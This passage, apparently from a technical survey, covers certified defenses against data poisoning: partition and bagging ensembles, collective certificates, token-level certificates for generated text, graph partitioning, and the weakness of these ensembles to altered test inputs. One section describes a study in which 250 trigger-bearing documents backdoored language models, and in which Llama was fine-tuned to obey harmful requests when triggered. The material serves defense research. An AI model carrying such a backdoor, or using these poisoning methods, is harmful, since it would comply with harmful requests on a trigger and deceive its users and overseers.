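The conjecture implies that base models that learn from less data would strengthen the defense. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen image changes, such as rotations and color shifts, during training. On CIFAR-10, base models trained this way needed only half the data to be about as accurate as the original ones. On GTSRB, they needed only a quarter to a third.

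The researchers then increased K until the base models were about as accurate as before. At similar certified accuracy, the ensembles tolerated about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB. The new models also trained for 600 or 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200, with smaller batches and a different learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the augmentation.

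In an earlier comparison, nearest-neighbor classifiers tolerated much more poison than DPA, which suggested that they learned more efficiently from the data. But when Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor rule with the same edge-based image features for DPA's base model, DPA became about as robust as those classifiers, so the classifiers' advantage had come from the features rather than the voting method.

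Wang and Feizi later proposed the same ratio as a rule of thumb for choosing K. It divides the size of the training set by the number of instances a single model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A defender can estimate that number by training one model on a small part of the data, without training the whole ensemble.

On the 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a single network trained on all the data was 52.5 percent accurate. DPA's accuracy was 35.9 percent with 3 models and 18.3 percent with 16. Voting raised accuracy by only 3 to 8 percentage points over a typical base model, which was not enough to make up for the accuracy each model lost by training on less data.

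The ensemble did better on an easier version of the task, in which the classifier named 100 classes and was counted correct if the right one was among them. On this version, the single network was 97.0 percent accurate and the ensemble of 16 was 83.2 percent accurate. Partitioning may therefore suit large datasets when the classifier only has to make coarse distinctions.

A one percent ceiling on ImageNet would require more than 25,000 models, each trained on about 50 images. Each model would see at most about 50 of the 1,000 classes, so for a given test image, about 95 percent of the models would have no example of the correct class. If models vote only for classes they have seen, even a perfect result would certify against only about 600 poisoned images, or 0.05 percent of the training set.

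### Training cost and trusted data

Training many models is less of an obstacle than the small amount of data each one gets. The computation needed to run a network grows roughly with the square of the width of its layers, so Wang and Feizi divided the width by the square root of K. In principle, the K narrow networks together then need about as much computation as one wide network. With 1,000 classes, however, the final layer requires a larger share of the computation, and narrowing the network reduces that layer's computation more slowly, so the ensembles were still slower at prediction.

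The rule stops working for very large ensembles. With 25,000 models, a layer 128 channels wide would shrink to less than one channel. Each model also needs a fixed amount of time for tasks such as starting the training program. In the MNIST experiments from 2020, increasing the number of models from 1,200 to 3,000 reduced the training time per model only from 0.33 to 0.27 minutes, so the total rose from 6.6 to 13.5 hours on one graphics card. The models can train in parallel.

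Pretrained features do far more than augmentation to reduce the data each base model needs. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the average base model was 75.8 percent accurate with features learned from all the unlabeled images and 23.2 percent accurate without them.

The certificate doesn't cover the data used to learn those features, so the defender has to trust it. For SS-DPA on CIFAR-10, that data is all 50,000 training images. If the extractor is trained on ImageNet, as in the bagging experiments, the defender has to trust more than a million further images. A poisoning rate calculated only from the remaining data doesn't measure the risk from these trusted images.

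Good features don't remove the limit either. In the easiest family of tasks for which Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture, the features are perfect, but the tolerated share is still inversely proportional to the number of classes.

### Certified counts and real attacks

Real attacks often need many more poisoned instances than the certified limit. Wang and Feizi found this on ImageNet with a pasted black square as the trigger, and the difference was much larger with a single black pixel, which is less conspicuous. The pixel had almost no effect with 384 poisoned images. With 1,281 images, or 0.1 percent of the training set, the attack succeeded in 67 percent of cases against a single network but in only 0.35 percent against an ensemble of 16. With 3,843 images, the rates were 81 and 2 percent.

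Wang and Feizi attribute the ensemble's resistance to what they call poisoning overfitting. A model that sees only a few poisoned images may memorize them without learning to react to the trigger in new ones. Partitioning leaves each model with about the same share of poisoned images. If an attack's success depended only on that share, partitioning wouldn't weaken the attack once it exceeded the certified size.

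### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Experiments on language models provide stronger evidence that the number of poisoned instances can matter more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. It reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

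The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, per parameter, so the larger models had more clean data. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total.

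Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

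The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, a difference of more than twentyfold.

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the poisoning rate separately by continuing the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with a trigger meant to make it switch from English to German. They varied the rate between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the attack succeeded about equally often after training on the same number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because the model was then updated on poisoned data fewer times.

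The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

The study doesn't establish that 250 documents could compromise a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive later safety training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia. They also tested only simple behaviors, and more complicated ones may require more poisoned data.

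### Why counts and rates give different pictures

The attack on the largest language model used 250 poisoned documents, a share of the data more than 100 times smaller than the 0.018 percent that DPA certified on CIFAR-10. But 250 is almost 28 times the 9 changes that this certificate covers. Which comparison matters depends on whether the attacker is limited by the share of the data they can poison or by the number of documents.

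If the attacker can produce only a fixed number of documents, more training data helps a defender who partitions it. DPA would need at least 500 models to certify 250 insertions, even if all the models agreed and voting on text were not a problem. Splitting the largest dataset in the study, 260 billion tokens, into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens per model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the largest model in the study. With ten times as much data, each model could be ten times as large, and the certificate would still cover 250 documents.

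More data doesn't help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. This would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. If all documents were similar in length, certifying against that rate of poisoning would limit each base model to 185 documents, however large the dataset became.

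The near-constant number of documents also suggests that dividing the data could protect language models against more poisoned documents than the certificate covers. If each of 16 base models withstood 100 poisoned documents, as the models in the study did, an attacker would need more than 900 to compromise a majority of nine, while the certificate could cover at most 8. Souly and colleagues didn't test ensembles, and fewer poisoned documents might be enough to compromise much smaller models.

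## Guarantees for many predictions, generated text and graphs

Certified accuracy treats each test input separately, as if the attacker could poison the training set differently for each one. A real attacker has to use one poisoned set for all of them, which often does less damage than the separate certificates suggest.

### One poisoned training set for every input

Suppose a DPA ensemble of five models classifies three photographs of cats.

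| Photograph | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog |
| B | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| C | dog | cat | cat | cat | dog |

Cat wins every vote by three to two. Switching one of the three cat votes to dog reverses the result, so each photograph has a pointwise certificate of zero, and certified accuracy at size 1 is zero.

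But one inserted instance can corrupt only one model. Corrupting model 1 can change the predictions for A and B but not for C, where model 1 already votes for dog. Corrupting either model 2 or model 3 can change A and C, corrupting model 4 can change B and C, and corrupting model 5 can change only B. No single instance can change all three predictions, so at least one of the three photographs keeps its correct label. An attacker with two instances can corrupt models 1 and 4 and change all three.

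This guarantee covers only the number of predictions that stay unchanged. The attacker decides which photographs keep their labels, so the guarantee does not protect the owner of any particular photograph.

### The collective certificate as an optimization problem

In 2022, Chen and colleagues developed a general version of this calculation for bagging, called a collective certificate. Their attacker knows the training data, the training procedure, the instances each model receives and the whole test set. The attacker chooses up to r training instances to poison. For each possible choice, the calculation has three steps:

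1. Mark every model whose training data includes a poisoned instance.
2. For each test input, remove the marked models' votes for the winning class. Then give each rival the votes of all marked models that had not already voted for it.
3. Count the test inputs on which some rival now beats the winner, either outright or by the tie rule.

The largest count over all possible choices is the most predictions that one attack can change. Subtracting it from the number of test inputs gives the collective certificate. Counting only the correctly classified inputs gives collective certified accuracy, and if the test set has only one input, the result is the pointwise certificate. The collective certificate is tight if the defender knows only the votes and which instances each model received.

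Checking every choice is impossible for a large training set. Chen and colleagues express the problem as a binary integer linear program, in which each variable is 0 or 1 and all the conditions are linear, and solve it with standard software. They also show that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

They therefore use two shortcuts, neither of which can underestimate the damage. The first is to divide the test set into groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the damage. The attacker can then use a different poisoned training set for each group, so the total is at least as large as the damage from any single attack. With one test input per group, the total equals the sum of the pointwise results. The second shortcut is to stop the software after a time limit, usually two seconds per test input, and use the upper bound on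 the damage found by then.

Larger groups of test inputs would give better certificates if the software had unlimited time, but under the time limit it finds only a loose bound for groups that are too large. On two image datasets, dividing the test set into groups usually gave better certificates than analyzing all the inputs together.

### Hash bagging

Ordinary bagging doesn't limit how many models can train on the same instance. If 40 models each train on a random 5 percent of 35,000 instances, an instance appears in two models' training sets on average, but a few instances will probably appear in nine or more. Poisoning three of these instances could be enough to corrupt more than half of the ensemble.

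Chen and colleagues limit this number with hash bagging. As in DPA, a hash function divides the training set into parts of about m instances, enough to train n/m models. If the defender wants more models, a second hash function divides the same training set differently, and so on. Each instance reaches at most one model per hash function.

In the example, two hash functions each split the training data into 20 parts, and each of the 40 parts trains one model. Every instance reaches exactly two models, so an attacker now needs at least 11 insertions or deletions to reach more than half of them. Hash bagging also makes the optimization problem much smaller, because the software can search over sets of corrupted models instead of sets of poisoned instances.

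With 50 models on CIFAR-10, the certificate for randomly drawn samples fell to zero at an attack size of five. Hash bagging still guaranteed that 53 percent of predictions would not change after ten insertions or deletions, and its accuracy without an attack was about the same as with randomly drawn samples.

The result of zero for random sampling depends on the attacker knowing which instances each model received. The certificate by Jia and colleagues instead averages over the random draw, and in the same experiment it still covered 15 percent of predictions for attacks of size five. Chen and colleagues rank this certificate last, but their results support that ranking only for small attacks.

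If a single hash function assigns the training data for all K models, hash bagging produces the same partition as DPA. In the experiments, certificates were largest in this case and slightly smaller when the models' data overlapped. Hash bagging therefore doesn't tolerate more poison than DPA, but it has the advantage of letting the defender choose K and m freely.

### How much the shared budget helps

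The next table compares the collective certificate with the sum of the pointwise ones. All ensembles used hash bagging with a single hash function, and each test set had 10,000 inputs. The Bank data covers the success of telephone marketing, the Electricity data covers price movements, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Data | K | Insertions or deletions | Predictions at risk, pointwise | Predictions at risk, collective | Reduction |
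|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 1 | 401 | 282 | 30% |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 5,314 | 5,070 | 5% |
| Electricity | 20 | 1 | 142 | 85 | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 693 | 528 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 2,732 | 2,146 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 4,680 | 4,088 | 13% |

The benefit usually shrinks as the attack grows, because an attacker who can corrupt many models has more combinations of models to choose from, and one of these is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

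On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 58.6 to 61.5 percent at size 5 and from 47.1 to 51.1 percent at size 10. A run-off election produces similar gains, also without retraining.

The size of an attack is the number of training instances inserted or deleted, so a replacement counts as two. The training procedure and every test input stay fixed, so the defender must know the inputs before calculating the certificate. For a classifier that receives inputs a few at a time, Chen and colleagues suggest calculating it over all the predictions made so far.

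### Certifying a sequence of tokens

A language model generates text by choosing one token at a time. Each choice is a classification whose result becomes part of the input to the next. A pointwise certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged. If an attacker changes the second token, that assumption fails for every later token.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* solves this problem by having the models vote on every token. As in DPA, each base model trains on its own part of the data. At each step, every model receives the prompt and the text so far and votes for the next token. The ensemble then adds the winning token to the text.

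The guarantee for the first L tokens is the smallest of their L separate certificates. If the attacker makes no more changes than this, the first token stays the same. The models then receive the same text for the second vote, so the second token also stays the same, and so on up to token L. The certificates in this example are invented.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for this token alone | 9 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
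| Guarantee for the text up to here | 9 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The guarantee can never increase as the text gets longer. One close vote, perhaps between two synonyms, weakens it for everything that follows.

### Ruling out a harmful answer

The paper calls this guarantee stability, because no token may change. This is stricter than many users need. Advice on cleaning a kitchen can begin with "You should" or "To clean" without harm, but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. The paper therefore defines a second property, validity, which means the attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

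Suppose 20 models vote on the word after "mix bleach with". Ten vote for "water", six for "cold", four for "warm" and none for "ammonia". An attacker can make "cold" win by switching two or three votes, depending on the tie rule. Making "ammonia" win takes six switches. The attacker moves four votes from "water" to "ammonia", which leaves "water" and "cold" with six each, and then moves one more from each of them. "Ammonia" then wins with six votes against five, five and four. Five changes are not enough, so the certificate against this word is five, whereas the certificate against any change is at most two.

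The paper's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates the number of votes needed in this way. For a phrase, it repeats the calculation for each token, assuming that the earlier tokens are already in the text, and takes the smallest result. This is more cautious than necessary, because the attacker has to force every token, so the largest result would also be a valid lower bound. The guarantee applies only to the exact wording tested and doesn't rule out the same advice in other words.

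### Tests on tool calls and safety training

One experiment tested a language model that chooses which external tool to call, such as a program for transferring money. The researchers divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each part. They counted every other valid tool call as a harmful output. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to cause one of these calls.

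That is almost the maximum possible with 500 votes. The models agreed closely because they all started from the same pretrained model, which the certificate assumes is trustworthy. The ensemble chose the correct tool in 67 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

A response took 150 seconds when one graphics processor ran the models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster but reduced its accuracy to 54 percent and the median to 163 examples.

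The other certification experiments concerned safety training. The researchers divided Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains pairs of better and worse answers, into 20 parts and trained ensembles based on three models with one to four billion parameters. The table shows the average number of tokens each guarantee covers. The last column uses helpful but potentially unsafe answers from the dataset and gives the certified length before an attacker could induce such an answer.

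| Model | Changed examples | Stable tokens, ordinary vote | Stable tokens, run-off | Tokens before a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 19.3 |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 21.8 |
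| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

The stability guarantee covers only about the first six to eight tokens, less than an ordinary sentence, even against a single changed example. The first token is still important because attacks often work by replacing the start of a refusal with the start of a compliant answer. With nine changed examples, a run-off certified the first token for 42 to 62 percent of prompts, and an ordinary vote certified it for 10 to 46 percent.

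The paper also adapts the collective certificate to several prompts or turns of a conversation, and reports that this extends the last column to at least 21 tokens with nine changed examples. That result needs checking, because the published formula finds the largest share of prompts an attack can change, while the theorem uses the same number as the share that stays safe.

Voting on short phrases instead of single tokens reduces the number of votes needed to check for harmful answers. With five-token phrases, the guarantees were similar to those for single tokens, and the check needed about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones because the models tended to give the same stock refusals. Longer phrases are riskier because models that agree on the content may word it slightly differently and so split their votes.

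In all these experiments, the certificate counts insertions and deletions of fine-tuning examples. The prompt, the pretrained model and the procedure for choosing tokens, including any random choices, stay fixed.

### Edges and labels as the objects that an attacker changes

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, its features describe the words in the paper, and an edge means that one paper cites another. A graph neural network predicts a paper's topic from the features of that paper and the papers connected to it. It usually trains on one large graph in which only some nodes have labels, then predicts the missing labels.

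The nodes are not independent training instances. Deleting a citation changes the information available about both papers, and often about other papers connected to them. If a defender divided the nodes among the base models, it would be unclear where to put an edge between nodes assigned to different models.

Gosch and colleagues therefore divide the edges, the labels or both, and give every model all the nodes and their features. They apply their general version of the partition theorem, treating the node features as known to be clean. They assign each label to a part by hashing its node's features. For an edge, they hash the two nodes' features in both orders and add the results, so it doesn't matter which node comes first.

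Each edge or label belongs to one part, so changing it affects at most one vote. Inserting or deleting an edge counts as one change, and moving an edge counts as two. Flipping a label counts as one, because the label stays in the same part. If the attacker can change both edges and labels, the certificate's limit applies to the total number of changes.

### Why a plain partition leaves too little graph

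This partition satisfies the theorem but leaves each model with very little training data. Cora-ML, a benchmark citation network, has 2,810 papers in seven classes. If 40 percent of the papers have labels and the defender creates 281 parts, each model gets four labels on average, too few to cover all seven classes. With 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy was about 40 percent, compared with 79 percent for a single network.

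Dividing the edges into more than about 50 parts leaves hardly any nodes connected within a part. The models then have to rely on node features, and a classifier that ignores edges would do just as well. Such a classifier was 74 percent accurate on Cora-ML, and no attack on the edges can affect it. A certificate against changed edges is therefore useful only where its certified accuracy exceeds that classifier's accuracy. Gosch and colleagues found that an earlier partition method, PGNNCert, stayed below this baseline on every dataset they tested.

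### Adding artificial labels and edges

Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA) has each model add artificial labels and edges to its own part before the final training. To add labels, it first spreads the known labels along the edges, since connected papers often share a topic. It then trains a network on the enlarged set and adds the network's most confident predictions as labels. To add edges, it connects nodes that a first network confidently places in the same class.

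One poisoned label may produce many wrong artificial labels, but they all stay in the same part, so the attacker still gains only one vote.

Self-training restored most of the lost accuracy. In one comparison of three network types, accuracy without an attack was about 80 percent with divided labels, 76 percent with divided edges and 67 percent with both. The 76 percent is only slightly better than the 68 to 74 percent that classifiers without edges achieved on the four main datasets. With 800 parts, each Cora-ML model receives about ten of the 7,981 real edges, and almost all the edges in its graph are artificial, so the ensemble resists attacks on the real edges partly because it makes little use of them.

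The certificates for labels are more convincing. Gosch and colleagues compared ST-GPA with LabelCert, the exact method from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5 percent of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 66.5 percent for ST-GPA and 68.7 percent for LabelCert, though the ST-GPA result had a standard deviation of 17.8 points across repetitions. With 10 percent flipped, ST-GPA reached 36.2 percent and LabelCert 32.6 percent. LabelCert analyzes the training of a single, infinitely wide network and is practical only for small sets of labels. ST-GPA also worked on a graph of 169,343 papers with 9,600 training labels.

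LabelCert also has a collective version, in which the attacker must choose one set of flipped labels for all the test nodes. As with bagging, the collective guarantee becomes harder to compute as the number of predictions grows.

ST-GPA is of little use on small graphs when an attacker can change both labels and edges. Dividing both limited the ensembles to about ten parts, and the method could certify almost no predictions against even one change. It also requires that connected nodes usually belong to the same class. On artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60 percent of edges connected nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70 percent did. In Cora, a related citation network, 81 percent of edges connect nodes of the same class.

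The edges that the attacker may change include those around the node being classified, because the same graph is used for training and prediction. The features of every node, including the one being classified, must stay fixed. Every model uses these features, and they determine where the edges and labels go, so an attacker who altered them could influence many votes at once.

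## Why a changed test input escapes the certificate

Like the graph certificates, the other voting defenses depend on information that every model shares, in this case the test input. They limit how many votes a poisoned training instance can change, but an attacker who alters the test input may change all the votes at once. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that these defenses remain vulnerable to a change in even one feature of that input.

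### Two training sets but only one input

The argument for DPA has four steps:

1. The certificate fixes the test input x and covers only changes to the training set T.
2. Every base model reads that input. Each model learns from its own part of the training data, but all of them classify the whole of x.
3. An inserted or deleted instance belongs to one part, so it changes at most one vote. A changed feature belongs to the input that all the models read, so it may change no votes, all K votes or any number in between.
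4. The proof works only if the number of changed votes is at most half the vote gap. The gap is never larger than K, so the proof tolerates at most K/2 changed votes, while a single changed feature can change K.

The vote gap therefore implies no limit on how much an attacker can achieve by changing the input, even if the vote is unanimous.

A defender can also compute a certificate at the altered input x′, but it compares f(U, x′) with f(T, x′). Relating either of these to the original prediction f(T, x) requires a separate guarantee that f(T, x′) = f(T, x). Whether that holds depends on how the trained models respond to changed inputs, which their vote counts on x don't measure.

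Levine and Feizi adapted DPA from randomized ablation, a defense against test-time attacks that change a few pixels. Randomized ablation makes many copies of the test image, hides most of the pixels in each copy and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. A changed pixel is visible in only some of the copies, so it can affect only some of the votes. DPA instead hides most of the training instances from each model, which limits how many votes one instance can affect. Every model still receives the complete test input, so a changed pixel can affect all the votes.

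### A unanimous vote that one feature can reverse

Suppose a task has two classes, 0 and 1, and ten features that each equal the label in every training instance. Other features are unrelated to the label but make each instance different, so the hash can spread the instances over K = 1,200 parts. Every part contains instances of both classes.

Each base model is a decision stump, a simple classifier that uses only the feature that best predicts the labels in its part of the training data. If several features tie, it uses the first. Each of the ten features predicts the labels perfectly in every part, so all 1,200 models use the first one.

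The table shows what happens to a test input whose correct class is 0.

| First feature | Other nine features | Votes for class 0 | Votes for class 1 | Prediction | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1 | 599 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The original prediction is unanimous and has a certificate of 600, the largest possible with 1,200 models. Changing the first feature reverses every vote, although the other nine features still indicate class 0. The new prediction is wrong, but its certificate is 599, one less than before only because class 0 wins ties. Changing all nine of the other features has no effect.

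Both certificates are correct. No combination of up to 599 insertions and deletions can change the wrong answer, so removing 599 instances that the defender suspected of being poisoned would not change it either.

A single mislabeled instance would not change even one of this ensemble's votes, because the ten features would still fit the remaining instances in that part of the training data much better than any unrelated feature. Reversing the prediction would therefore take many more than 601 poisoned instances, although changing one feature of the test input is enough to reverse it.

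Suppose instead that each base model predicts the class that most of the ten features indicate, with ties going to class 0. The vote on the original input is again 1,200 to 0 and the certificate is again 600, but an attacker has to change six features to reverse the prediction. A formula that used only the vote counts would give both ensembles the same guarantee against changed features. Since a single change defeats the first ensemble, that guarantee would have to be zero.

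### Why better voting methods do not repair this

Adding models makes the certificate larger but doesn't help against a changed feature. With 12,000 decision stumps, the vote on the original input is 12,000 to 0, and the certificate is 6,000. Changing the first feature still reverses every vote, and the wrong prediction then has a certificate of 5,999.

Finite Aggregation calculates how many votes each bucket of training instances can change, but the test input's features are not in any bucket. The first feature still matches the label in every instance of the overlapping parts, so every stump picks the same feature as before.

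In a run-off, each model's second-round vote depends on the same altered input. With two classes, the second round repeats the first, but with more classes, the attacker may be able to change the scores that determine both rounds.

Bagging has the same problem. Almost every possible subsample contains both classes, so almost every possible model uses the first feature. Changing that feature in the test input reduces the label probability of class 0 from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Collective certificates and EnsembleCert don't help either, because both keep the test inputs fixed.

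If each stump instead used one of the ten features, chosen at random, changing one feature would affect about 120 models, and class 0 would still win by about 1,080 votes to 120. However, this protection comes from the models using different features, and would be just as strong if they all trained on the same instances. A defense can turn it into a guarantee by dividing the features among the models.

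DPA's separate random seeds make the models' mistakes less alike, but they don't limit how many models a changed feature can affect. In the original example, different seeds would make no difference because the stumps involve no randomness.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Real models don't usually all depend on one feature, but they often fail on the same altered inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changing an image almost imperceptibly can make a neural network misclassify it. Such an image is usually called an adversarial example. They also split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. They report that networks trained on one half also misclassified a relatively large share of the adversarial examples made for a network trained on the other. Researchers call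 this effect transfer.

Transfer is especially harmful to a voting ensemble if the fooled models all choose the same wrong class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that they often do. The paper suggests that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A learning algorithm that generalizes well will find similar weights in different samples of the same kind of data, so the resulting models respond in similar ways to the same change.

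Suppose, for example, that two linear classifiers each assign a weight of +1 or −1 to each of 1,000 pixels, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the first classifier's score. That score falls by 100. If the second classifier's weights have the same sign for 800 of the pixels, those pixels lower its score by 80 and the other 200 raise it by 20, so it falls by 60, even though the attacker never examined that classifier. If the signs matched for only 500 pixels, as they would on average between unrelated classifiers, the second score would not change.

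The linear explanation accounts for many, but not all, of the shared mistakes that the 2014 paper tested. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the effect more directly. Around an input, they found adversarial changes in about 25 independent directions, and two different models shared a significant fraction of them. The models' decision boundaries, where their predictions switch from one class to another, were also close together in arbitrary directions. But they also constructed cases in which attacks do not transfer.

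The experiment most similar to DPA is by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They divided 50,000 MNIST images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model on each set with each of five learning methods. They then made adversarial versions of 10,000 test images for each of the 25 models and tested how many fooled the other models trained with the same method.

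Transfer was strongest for logistic regression, a linear method, where more than 94 percent of the adversarial inputs made for one model also fooled each of the others. The rate was at least 49 percent for neural networks and lower for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers, although none of the methods was immune.

These results show that training on separate data does not by itself prevent shared weaknesses, but the rates may not apply to a typical DPA ensemble. In DPA with 1,200 models on MNIST, each model trains on about 50 images instead of 10,000, and models trained on so little data may differ more from each other. The attack on the neural networks was also strong, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who can change only a few features.

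Ensembles built on a shared feature extractor have a more direct weakness, because an attacker can target every base model through that one network. In SS-DPA and some of the bagging experiments, the base models receive only the features that the extractor computes from each image. Suppose an attacker alters a cat image until its features match those of a dog image. Each base model must then give both images the same label, so the altered image also receives the dog image's certificate. An approximate match may be enough in practice.

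### Recent evidence on transfer

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that adversarial inputs still transfer between models, though how often varies greatly.

Adversarial training is one response to test-time attacks. It trains a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that this makes models more robust to direct attacks, but that adversarial inputs made using these models are also more effective against other models. Such inputs reduced the average accuracy of ordinary models to 26.58 percent. They reduced the accuracy of other adversarially trained models even further, although these models resisted inputs made using ordinary ones. The paper suggests that adversarial training leads different models to rely on similar features. The attack allowed large pixel changes, and smaller changes would probably fool other models less often.

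If this result also holds for models trained on separate parts of the data, making every base model more robust in the same way could leave them all with the same weakness. The experiments did not test partitioned ensembles.

Transfer can also be very weak. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested adversarial inputs made against each of eight image classifiers on the other seven. No model was completely immune, but between one pair the transfer rate was only 0.6 percent. This rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the second model misclassified, including any it would have misclassified without the attack, so the attack itself may have caused even fewer mistakes.

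Defenders can also deliberately train models to differ. *What's in the box?!* (2021) presents a training method for sets of three to eight models that makes attacks on one model less likely to work on the others. These sets resisted transferred attacks much better than three adversarially trained models that differed only in their random seeds. However, adding such a method to DPA would invalidate the certificate if the models influenced one another during training, because a poisoned instance in one part could then affect several votes.

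Results from different transfer studies are hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found no standard way of evaluating transfer attacks, which may bias the reported results. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) distinguishes transfer from stronger attacks. In a pure transfer test, the attacker creates an input with one system and tries it on another without adapting the input or querying the second system.

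An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can search directly for a change that affects most of the votes, instead of fooling one base model and hoping that the others make the same mistake. Certificates against poisoning assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense, so a fair assessment of test-time attacks should assume the same. Transfer rates may underestimate the danger from such an attacker.

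Even an accurate transfer rate between pairs of models doesn't determine the outcome of a vote. Suppose half of the adversarial inputs made for any base model also fool any other base model. Half of the inputs might fool nearly all the models and the rest almost none, in which case the ensemble would fail about half the time. Or each input might fool a different half of the models, and if their wrong votes were spread over many classes, the correct class would still win easily.

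### How much voting helps in practice

Voting carries no guarantee against changed test inputs, and it failed to stop many of them in an experiment by Papernot and colleagues. Their ensemble chose the most common label from five models, each trained with a different method: a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbor classifier. Adversarial inputs made for the logistic regression model alone fooled the ensemble 44.14 percent of the time.

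Voting provided some protection. The same inputs fooled the support vector machine in 91.43 percent of cases and the decision tree in 87.42 percent. If these two models and the logistic regression model had usually chosen the same wrong digit, they would have outvoted the other two models, and the ensemble would have failed much more often. The wrong votes were probably often split between different digits. Tasks with only two classes, such as separating malware from harmless software, lack this protection because all the wrong votes go to the same class.

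The ensemble was still less robust than its best member, the neural network. No set of adversarial inputs in the experiment fooled the network more than 38.27 percent of the time. Papernot and colleagues made none of the inputs specifically for the ensemble, because they had no method for that.

These experiments do not directly measure how well a bagged or partitioned ensemble resists test-time attacks. The five voting models were all trained on the same data, and Papernot and colleagues tested the models trained on separate data individually. It would be more informative to train an ensemble such as DPA on clean data, search for small changes to test inputs that reverse its vote, and compare the results with those for a single network of similar accuracy.

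Researchers have also proposed bagging as a defense against test-time attacks. Levine and Feizi cite a 2016 paper by Smutz and Stavrou as an example and describe the defense as empirical, meaning it comes without a proof. A defender can, for example, treat disagreement among the models as a warning. If an altered input fools some models but not others, the vote will be unusually close, and the defender can reject the input or pass it to a person.

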